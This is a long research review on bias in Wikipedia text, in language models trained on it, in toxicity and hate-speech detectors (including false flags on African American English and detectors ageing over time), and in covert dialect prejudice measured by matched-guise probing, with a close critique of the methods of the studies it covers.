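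The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, found the marriage in the "Career" section of her Wikipedia article and in the "Personal Life" section of his. To see how common this was, they used a program to pick out words for events, such as "wedding" or "election", in the biographies of celebrities in eight occupations. For each event, they divided its odds in men's sections by its odds in women's. If "wedding" accounted for 10 of 1,000 events in men's career sections and 40 of 1,000 in women's, the ratio would be (10/990) ÷ (40/960), or about 0.24.

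In five of the eight occupations, including writers and actors, words for marriages or weddings were among the five events most skewed towards women's career sections. They were not among the top five for men's career sections in any occupation. Sun and Peng also swapped men's and women's names in the same sentences to test whether the program detected events better for one sex, and corrected the counts where it did.

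Simple comparisons between groups can still mislead. The words most typical of men's biographies include "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia has many more biographies of male athletes than of female ones. To avoid this problem, Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, paired each biography with a similar one from another group. They judged similarity by the category labels that editors attach to articles and gave rare labels more weight, so sharing "American short story writers" counted for more than sharing "Living people". Their data covered 444,045 biographies of living people from March 2020.

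| Group | Average length in words | Length of matched articles | Language editions | Editions of matched articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 669 | 792 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| African Americans | 943 | 959 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Asian Americans | 792 | 854 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Hispanic Americans | 1,017 | 1,027 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

The differences in length are statistically significant for women and Asian Americans, and the differences in language editions are significant for every group except Hispanic Americans. Without matching, articles about African Americans would have looked much longer than those about other Americans (902 words against 711). Field and colleagues found that women's articles are shorter, while Wagner and colleagues found them slightly longer. Besides matching articles, Field and colleagues excluded very short ones and those about people who had died, and any of these choices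 could explain the disagreement.

Field and colleagues could not build a comparison group of white Americans because Wikipedia editors rarely label anyone as white. Barack Obama's article belonged to the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's belonged to "Governors of Texas". The researchers instead used Americans without a racial label, about 90% of whom were white. They found a similar pattern with gender identity. The "Personal Life" section took up 7.3% of the average article about a transgender woman and 1.9% of the matched article about a cisgender man, though there were only 134 such pairs. A model trained on these articles could learn to treat being white or cisgender as the default, but the researchers did not train any models.

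The racial comparisons also provide little evidence about tone, because they measure how long articles are, how often people edit them and how many languages they appear in. A long article available in eight languages can still focus on its subject's arrest.

### Wikipedia compared with the wider web

Training the same model on different sources is a direct way to find out what Wikipedia contributes. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* with BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They trained four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, a Common Crawl corpus, and the two combined.

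Their gender test compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", for 28 occupations. The gap for each occupation is

ln(p_she / π_she) − ln(p_he / π_he)

where p is the probability of the pronoun when the model can see the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 when the job is hidden, and 0.3 and 0.6 when the job is "nurse". The gap is ln 3 − ln 0.5, or about 1.8. If the probabilities did not change when the model saw the job, the gap would be zero, however much the model favoured "he" in general.

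The gap, in either direction, grew slightly with model size in the Wikipedia models and seemed to shrink in the Common Crawl models. Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's surplus of men's biographies may be part of the reason. But the formula removes most of the effect of a general surplus, so the association between particular jobs and particular pronouns must matter too. The researchers' word counts only partly support this. Masculine pronouns appeared with "professor" relatively more often in Wikipedia, but feminine pronouns appeared with "nurse" more often in Common Crawl. For most of the listed occupations, the two sources did not differ significantly.

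Models trained on Common Crawl produced more abusive language than those trained on Wikipedia. The researchers had the models complete sentences about some 50 identity groups and used a separate program to rate how negative the completions were. The Common Crawl models often produced words like "stupid" and "insane", while the Wikipedia models tended towards "injured" and "wounded". The program also rated the training sentences that mentioned the groups, and these were more negative in Common Crawl in almost every case. A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia may therefore reduce insults without reducing stereotypes about who does which job.

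Finally, Ali and colleagues trained each model further to detect toxic sentences. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences about the groups, whichever source they were first trained on. But error rates stayed unusually high for sentences with words such as "gay" and "homosexual". The researchers attribute this to the examples used in the second round of training.

All of these models trained for only 8,000 steps, which left them weaker than Google's released BERT. The contrast in abuse is clear and has an obvious source in the text, but the contrast in gender stereotyping is less clear because it rests on small trends across four model sizes.

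### Training on Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 and 2024

Ali and colleagues varied the source of the training text but not its date, which Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) varied in *From n-gram to Attention*. They trained 243 small models on about 1.5 million sentences each from copies of Wikipedia made in August 2018, October 2020 and April 2024.

Of these, 81 were n-gram models, an older type that predicts each word from how often it followed the previous one, three or five words in the training text. The other 162 were transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3. Half of the transformers used standard attention, which lets the model use all the earlier words in a text, and half used a sparse version that leaves out many of them. For each design and year, the researchers also trained versions on text mixed with some or all of 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

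They scored every model on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs about race, gender, religion and six other subjects. One sentence in each pair is meant to express a stereotype and the other to contradict or weaken it. In one pair, both sentences begin "Hanson pretended to swallow even though he spit out the", and the stereotyped version ends with "Indian food" while the other ends with "American food".

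A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. The two sentences differ only in their last two words, so only those affect the comparison. Suppose a model gives "Indian" a probability of 0.002 and then "food" 0.3, for a product of 0.0006. If it gives "American" 0.004 and then "food" 0.05, the product is 0.0002. The stereotyped sentence has the higher probability, so the pair counts as 1; otherwise it would count as 0. The score is the average over all pairs, so 0.5 is neutral, and a higher score means the model more often gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

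These are the average scores for models trained on Wikipedia alone:

| Type of model | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with standard attention | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Transformers with sparse attention | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| n-gram models | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that the date of the training text significantly affects bias. The 2018 models, trained on the oldest text, have the lowest scores, although they should have the highest if older text carried more prejudice. With standard attention, they preferred the stereotyped sentence in only about a third of the pairs. Taken at face value, the scores mean the oldest text produced models that leaned against stereotypes, and later text brought them closer to neutral.

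The paper is also inconsistent about how long the change lasted. Kabir and colleagues report no significant change between 2018 and 2024, but their table marks the rise from 0.34 to 0.45 as significant.

### Differences between the samples

The three samples differ in more than their dates. Sentences average 22 words in the 2018 sample, 29 in the 2020 sample and 15 in the 2024 sample. The number of different words falls from about 892,000 in 2020 to 503,000 in 2024. Changes in how Wikipedia is written do not explain sentences becoming half as long in under four years. Kabir and colleagues took the three copies from separate uploads to Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and the uploaders probably cleaned the text and split it into sentences in different ways. As a result, the 2020 models learned from almost twice as many words as the 2024 models. The scores do not rise or fall steadily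 with sentence length, so length alone cannot explain them, but the effects of different preparation could easily be mistaken for effects of date.

The researchers checked whether chance in the choice of sentences could produce such gaps. They trained identical models on three separate sets of 100,000 sentences from the 2020 copy, and the standard-attention scores ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The check does not rule out differences in how each year's copy was prepared, because all three sets came from the same upload. The significance tests have the same weakness. Each yearly average for a type of transformer covers nine models, but all nine were trained on the same sample, so the tests compare three samples rather than three years.

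Adding a very small amount of text also removed the difference. When Kabir and colleagues added all 1,000 stereotyped sentences, 0.07% of the total, the standard-attention averages became 0.48, 0.47 and 0.48. The 2018 score rose by 0.14, slightly more than the original gap between 2018 and 2020.

The n-gram scores have a separate problem, which follows from how these models handle word sequences they have never seen. One method, Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count. A word's probability is then

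(C(context, word) + 1) / (C(context) + V)

where C is the number of times something occurs in the training text and V is the number of different words. If the context never occurred, both counts are zero and every possible word gets the same probability, 1/V. In a model that looks back five words, most contexts in the test sentences will be new, so two sentences of equal length will often get exactly the same probability. The scoring rule counts such a tie as 0, as if the model had rejected the stereotype.

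This probably explains why scores under Laplace smoothing fall from 0.51 for models that use one previous word to 0.26 for those that use five. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the cause is either a bias against stereotypes or instability. A third method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, avoids most ties by falling back on shorter contexts. Its scores stay between 0.48 and 0.50 and barely differ between years, with a standard deviation below 0.005 across the three copies.

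Model size also matters. Kabir and colleagues trained somewhat larger transformers, with 12 million to 14 million parameters, in some of the same configurations. These models all scored between 0.45 and 0.55, a range too narrow for a gap of 0.13 between years. Adding stereotyped sentences did not raise their average score, which fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Even these models are about 12,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The low 2018 scores may reflect the very small size of the models more than the content of Wikipedia in 2018.

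### Problems with CrowS-Pairs

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks by Su Lin Blodgett and four co-authors, criticizes CrowS-Pairs and other benchmarks. Ali and colleagues cite it as evidence that researchers can easily choose a measure that does not fit their question.

Some of the sample pairs that Kabir and colleagues print contain sentences of different lengths, which skews the comparison because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability. One pair contrasts "Women don't know how to drive" with "Men know how to drive", which is a word shorter. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.1 would rate the first at one in a million and the second at one in 100,000, and would appear unprejudiced only because of the word count. Another pair replaces "teenager" with "old man", and the extra word makes the stereotyped sentence more likely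 by comparison.

Other pairs do not compare two groups. In one, people cater to a man because of his "autism" in one sentence and his "kindness" in the other, and a model may prefer the second just because "kindness" is a more common word. Common phrases could also explain why sexual orientation had the highest average score of the nine subjects in all three types of model. One pair on that subject contrasts "the gay man" with "the straight man", and writers may specify that a man is gay more often than that he is straight.

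These faults make CrowS-Pairs scores close to 0.5 hard to interpret, but a model that strongly prefers stereotypes should still score higher than one that does not.

### Jobs and pronouns in the text itself

Kabir and colleagues also compared the text of the three copies directly, without a model or benchmark. They counted sentences that paired "he", "she" or a related pronoun with one of three high-prestige jobs (doctor, engineer, professor) or three low-prestige ones (nurse, cashier, janitor). They then calculated the share of each sex's job mentions that were high-prestige. The men's share exceeded the women's by 0.07 in 2018, 0.12 in 2020 and 0.15 in 2024.

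The growing number of women's biographies would suggest the opposite, and Kabir and colleagues propose that the COVID-19 pandemic may have amplified existing biases. A rough calculation makes that doubtful for 2020. According to Women in Red, Wikipedia had about 1.57 million biographies at the end of 2018 and 1.78 million in January 2021, so nearly nine in ten of the biographies in the later count already existed in 2018. If the gap in those stayed at 0.07, the gap in the new ones would have to be almost 0.5 to raise the average to 0.12. Editors also revise old articles, but hardly enough to explain the increase.

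The published figures do not quite fit the paper's formula either. Every job counted is either high-prestige or low-prestige, so the gap for low-prestige jobs should be the same size as the gap for high-prestige jobs, in the opposite direction. But it is smaller by 0.01 in 2018 and 2020 and by 0.02 in 2024. More importantly, the counts come from the same three Kaggle uploads as the models' training text, so how each uploader prepared the text could have affected the counts too.

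## Toxicity and hate-speech detectors

Websites use automatic detectors to decide which comments to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. A detector gives each comment a score, and the website acts on comments that score above a chosen threshold. Many detectors start as a pretrained language model such as BERT, which developers train further on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. These detectors can pick up bias from the pretraining text, the labelled comments, or both.

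A false alarm silences the comment's writer, while a miss leaves the target of abuse unprotected. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that a website cannot fix both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it to spare speakers of a dialect from false alarms also lets through more of the abuse aimed at them.

### Wikipedia comments and the word "gay"

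Perspective, a free detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, learned from comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a Jigsaw detector trained on 127,820 of these comments. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a conference organiser, show a score of 0.82 out of 1 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today.

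The word counts explain these scores. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was therefore about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

A detector that relied on this word alone would rate any comment containing it as probably toxic. The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 12% for "white", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual", so the distortion in this data was much worse for sexual orientation than for race.

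To correct it, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They added enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples down to the overall share, treating short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the detector on 77,000 made-up sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity word, and added up the differences between each word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29%, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The choice of passages mattered, since adding 4,620 random ones instead raised the total by 5%.

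Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of their language models' output and to reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). When developers filter training data with a detector, it can mistakenly remove harmless text from the next model's corpus, as the blocklist did with C4. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

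### False flags on African American English

Two 2019 studies showed that detectors flag AAE more often than other English. Both identified AAE with the tweet-based dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of labelled tweets. In both, the more strongly a dialect classifier associated a tweet with African American English (AAE), the more likely annotators were to have labelled it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). The researchers trained a detector on each collection. The first wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. The second, which looked for abuse, wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%. Among tweets that annotators had objected to, both detectors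 were more likely to pass White-aligned ones as harmless than AAE ones.

The 46.3% figure comes from tweets collected by searching for terms from a hate-speech list. Annotators considered 77% of them offensive, so the figure does not apply to everyday tweets. On a much broader set of 56 million tweets, the same detector rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, and White-aligned tweets 18.5%. Another set avoids relying on the dialect classifier because its users had stated their own race. In that set, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

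Perspective showed a similar pattern in Sap's examples. It gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday" and 6% to "I saw him yesterday", although AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained detectors on five collections, including the two that Sap used. They tested the detectors on tweets by users who wrote mostly in Black-aligned or mostly in White-aligned language. In nine of 11 comparisons, the detectors assigned a negative label, such as hate speech or harassment, significantly more often to Black-aligned tweets. One detector labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned and 6.5% of White-aligned tweets offensive, while another labelled 3.2% and 2.3% harassment. Some of the difference reflected vocabulary, since one reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned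 tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. When the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, most gaps shrank but did not disappear.

Davidson and colleagues deliberately used simple detectors that counted words and short phrases and had no pretrained component. The detectors' bias must therefore have come from the labelled tweets, through how researchers collected them, how annotators judged them, or both.

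Sap and colleagues tested the annotators' role by asking paid workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without any information about dialect, workers answered "yes" for 42.5% of AAE tweets. The share was 33.1% among workers told that a tweet was probably in AAE, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the experiment shows that the same tweet can get a different label depending on what the annotator knows about it. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap's team in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

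Labels are a source of bias separate from the authorship, filtering and date of a pretraining corpus. A developer could pretrain a model on perfectly balanced text and still teach it to flag African American English (AAE) as toxic by fine-tuning it on biased labels.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The bias is still measurable in toxic-bert, a public detector made by fine-tuning BERT on comments from a Jigsaw competition. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets, and their average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high. But half of the AAE tweets had toxicity scores below about 0.05, so a minority with high scores accounted for most of the average. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and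 compared different tweets, not the same message in two dialects. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what people wrote about or how much they swore. The model's makers now recommend a newer version, which Ghimire did not test.

Commercial services have related problems. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often treated identity words such as "black" as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate speech, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed without slurs, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The errors resemble those Dixon's team described seven years earlier, and they harm the same groups both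 by removing their posts and by failing to protect them.

Detectors have particular difficulty with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four detectors correctly recognized as harmless only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences containing such slurs. The same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data had many more examples of it.

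We have less direct evidence on how the newest systems treat AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) states that detectors disproportionately flag AAE-like text even when it doesn't mention race, but it cites earlier research for this claim. Deas and colleagues also included toxicity filters in their filter test, but their AAE sample is doubtful, so the test is weak evidence on this point.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models built to check messages for harm. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three authors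 work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software. The results suggest that progress in moderation can leave some groups behind, but they don't show whether AAE speakers are among them, because the test compared languages rather than dialects.

### Changing only the pretraining text

The studies of AAE show the effects of biased labels. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) kept the labels constant and changed the pretraining text.

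The researchers gathered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, making six collections of similar size. They removed posts that an existing detector flagged as hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing. They then further trained separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each collection.

The researchers measured political leaning with the 62 statements of the political compass test, one of which is that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. They had RoBERTa fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". The answers produce a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

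The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64, while news had the larger effect on the economic score. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, did not make the model's scores extreme.

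Feng and colleagues also split each collection at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump first became president. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the political centre than those trained on the earlier text, which suggests that they had absorbed the period's growing polarisation.

Next, the researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same 76,736 labelled examples for each. Overall, the five detectors were almost equally good, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless posts) between 88.3% and 88.8%. They differed more when the researchers scored them separately by the group that the hate speech targeted:

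| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions scored higher than both right-leaning ones for the first four groups in the table and for Asian and Latino people. The order was reversed for white people. In one example, the right-leaning versions missed a complaint about "race mixing with asians". In another, only the right-leaning versions caught a joke about priests abusing children, which is labeled as hate speech against Christians in the researchers' data.

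Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against men. The scores do not support this, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text had the lowest score for men and the one trained on right-leaning news had the highest.

The differences are small, mostly one or two points, and the paper gives no margin of error for individual groups. If the two sides were equal, both left-leaning versions would beat both right-leaning ones for one or two of the ten groups by chance. They did so for six, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect, though the ten results are not independent because they come from the same four models.

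The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained the models to detect misinformation. Left-leaning versions flagged false claims from right-leaning outlets more readily than those from left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the opposite. Combining the partisan detectors improved results on both tasks but required running several models. For hate speech, balanced accuracy rose to 90.2%, compared with 88.8% for the best single version.

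Because the labels and starting model were the same, the experiment shows that pretraining text can make a detector less fair to some groups. Political opinion may not be the reason, since left- and right-leaning sites also write about different subjects, and a model that has learned from more text about a group may be better at recognising attacks on it. The effect is also far smaller than Sap's 37-point gap in false alarms on AAE, so labels look like the more important cause of the AAE problem. However, the two measures are not directly comparable, and Feng's team added only a limited amount of text to models that had already learned from much more.

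### How detectors age

A detector trained on old comments may fail to recognise new forms of abuse. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tested this with five collections of social media posts in four languages. They split each collection into training and test posts both randomly, which mixes posts from all dates, and chronologically, with the oldest 70% for training and the newest 15% for testing. If detectors trained on old posts are worse at judging new ones, they should score lower on the chronological split than on the random one.

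The measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) and recall R (the share of abusive posts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts. The detectors are RoBERTa for English and versions of BERT for the other languages.

| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Drop |
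|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Longer periods went with larger drops except in the Chinese collection, which shows that time alone does not make a detector fail. Jin and colleagues trace the difference mainly to how researchers found the posts. Searches for the Chinese collection used general terms such as "feminism", while those for the 33-month English collection also included *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Tweets about the show's contestants dominated the later abuse, but the detector's training data contained hardly any such tweets. Some of these misses may also matter less than the scores suggest.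 One missed tweet, which annotators had labelled sexist, called a contestant "such a horrible person" and said nothing about women.

The drop came from missed abuse. A version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on 11 sets of hateful and toxic posts found 84.0% of the abusive tweets in the random split and 40.2% in the chronological one. (The paper's overall averages imply that the second figure is nearer 47%, which is still a large fall.) It also correctly passed more of the harmless tweets in the chronological split, 97.4% compared with 91.6% in the random one. Ageing therefore mainly hurts the targets of abuse, unlike bias against AAE, which mainly hurts people who want to speak.

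That extra training reduced the drop from 16.9 to 12.9 points. Deleting words tied to particular topics reduced it further, to 9.7, but only because the detector's score fell more on the random split than on the newest tweets, where it went from 74.7 to 72.1.

### Twenty models on newer language

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models scored lower on hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o had the best overall results, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 for other posts stayed at about 0.74. Its training data ran to October 2023, so its training cutoff does not explain the drop. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older meanings because the training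 text contains more evidence for them. "Gammon", for example, meant ham long before it became a British political insult.

A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that hateful posts became rarer, which tends to lower F1 for those posts. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero for hateful posts every year, almost certainly because it labelled everything harmless. If so, its F1 for harmless posts is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are harmless. This score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so s rose from about 50% to 71%. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022 but became somewhat less accurate, because it wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless posts in 2022, up from 31% in 2017.

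In a second test, the researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined term with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their classification of more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9.4% and Perspective for 2.9%. Swapping in an ordinary synonym can also change a model's classification, so not every change means that a model handles new words poorly.

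The study also compared these results with four standard hate-speech benchmarks, whose test sentences stay the same each year. Models that ranked high on the benchmarks did not reliably rank high on the new tests. Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe most of the correlations as negative or close to zero, but with only 20 models, the margins of error are wide and include zero for all eight correlations. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector handles changing language well.

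Newer pretraining text did not solve the problem in this study, which included TimeLMs, smaller models that their developers keep training on recent tweets. TimeLMs' scores varied little from year to year, and their classifications changed for only 0.3% of the sentences with new words. However, they had the lowest average score of all the models on the Reddit posts (0.37, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o). Because the models also differ in size and design, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the newer tweets.

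Training on newer labelled posts has worked better. Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Italian hate speech by Florio and colleagues, which found that training posts closer in date to the test posts greatly improved a detector, while simply adding more posts did not. Such updates can help a detector recognise new targets and topics, but they are less likely to reduce false flags on AAE, because annotators who don't recognise the dialect can mislabel a new tweet as easily as an old one.

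## How models judge speakers of African American English

A toxicity detector scores a comment, but a general-purpose language model can also judge the person who wrote it, for example when an employer uses the model to screen job applicants. A model's bias is overt if it appears when a prompt names a group, and covert if it appears when the prompt only implies the group, for example through dialect. A test for overt bias can miss covert bias, because a model may complete a sentence about Black people with praise but a sentence about someone who writes in African American English with an insult.

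### From recordings to word probabilities

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique to study covert bias in people since 1960. In its classic form, a person fluent in two languages or dialects records the same message in both. Listeners, who think they are hearing two different people, rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. The voice and the message stay the same, so any difference in the ratings must come from the language or dialect.

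Such judgments affect where people can live. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes tests in which white and minority callers asked US landlords for appointments to view rental properties. The landlords turned the minority callers away far more often.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models by using tweets instead of recordings, and called it matched-guise probing. They put each AAE tweet into prompts that never mentioned race, such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be', and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They then repeated this with a Standard American English (SAE) version of the tweet. For example, one AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and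 its SAE version begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

For a trait word x and n pairs of texts, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln( P(x | AAE text i) / P(x | SAE text i) )

A positive score means that the model links the word more strongly with AAE, and a negative score means that it links the word more strongly with SAE. Suppose there are three pairs, and a model gives "lazy" these probabilities:

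| Pair | After the AAE text | After the SAE text | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.004 | −0.69 |

The average is 0.27, and e^0.27 is 1.31, so switching from SAE to AAE typically makes "lazy" about 31% more likely. The word's overall frequency does not affect this result, because a common word is more probable after both versions and the division cancels this out.

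Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, plus 2,000 unpaired tweets from the collection that Blodgett's team sorted by dialect. For the unpaired tweets, they compared a word's average probability after the AAE tweets with its average after the SAE tweets. Unpaired tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, which makes the comparison less controlled but closer to real use, since two job applicants rarely post the same message. Small changes in a prompt can shift a model's predictions, so they averaged the trait results over nine prompts.

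### The trait words

The researchers compared the models with people by using the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969, and a follow-up from 2012. Participants in these studies chose the five adjectives from a list of 84 that they thought best described a group, such as African Americans. Only 37 of the adjectives were usable, because the others are not single units in every model's vocabulary. These are some of the strongest associations among the 37:

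| Source | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, given AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, given AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, given the word "Black" | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

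GPT-4 shows the contrast between overt and covert bias most clearly. It produced five positive words when the prompt named Black people and five negative ones when only the dialect implied the group. Not every model shows this contrast, since GPT-2's words included "dirty" and "suspicious" even when the prompt named Black people.

Hofmann and colleagues also measured how highly each model ranked the words that people had chosen. Their agreement score is 1 if a model's top five words match people's top five in the same order, and a random ranking scores 0.16 on average. A longer preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the scores for each set of tweets. Agreement with the 1933 words was 0.38 for the paired tweets and 0.28 for the unpaired tweets, while agreement with the 2012 words was 0.21 for both.

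These scores only describe how the adjectives rank. To measure the size of the effect, the researchers subtracted the average association score of the other adjectives from that of the 1933 stereotype words. This "stereotype strength" was 0.097 for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 on the paired tweets, which means that switching to AAE raised the probability of the stereotype words by about 10% relative to the other adjectives. GPT-3.5's figure of 0.187, which includes the unpaired tweets, corresponds to about 21%. A shift of this size can change the outcome of a close decision, though it is far from making the models call every AAE speaker lazy.

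### Other dialects and random errors

A model might respond to any dialect, or to any text that looks wrong, the same way it responds to AAE. Hofmann and colleagues tested both possibilities on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. To test the first, they used short stories with versions in SAE, AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. To test the second, they gave each word in the SAE tweets a 25% chance of being randomly altered, for example by deleting it or adding a letter.

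| Text compared with its SAE version | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| Tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 |

AAE evoked the stereotypes about twice as strongly as Appalachian English, and Indian English had no statistically significant effect. Appalachian English shares some grammar with AAE, such as "ain't", and Americans hold some similar stereotypes about its speakers, so a weaker effect in the same direction makes sense.

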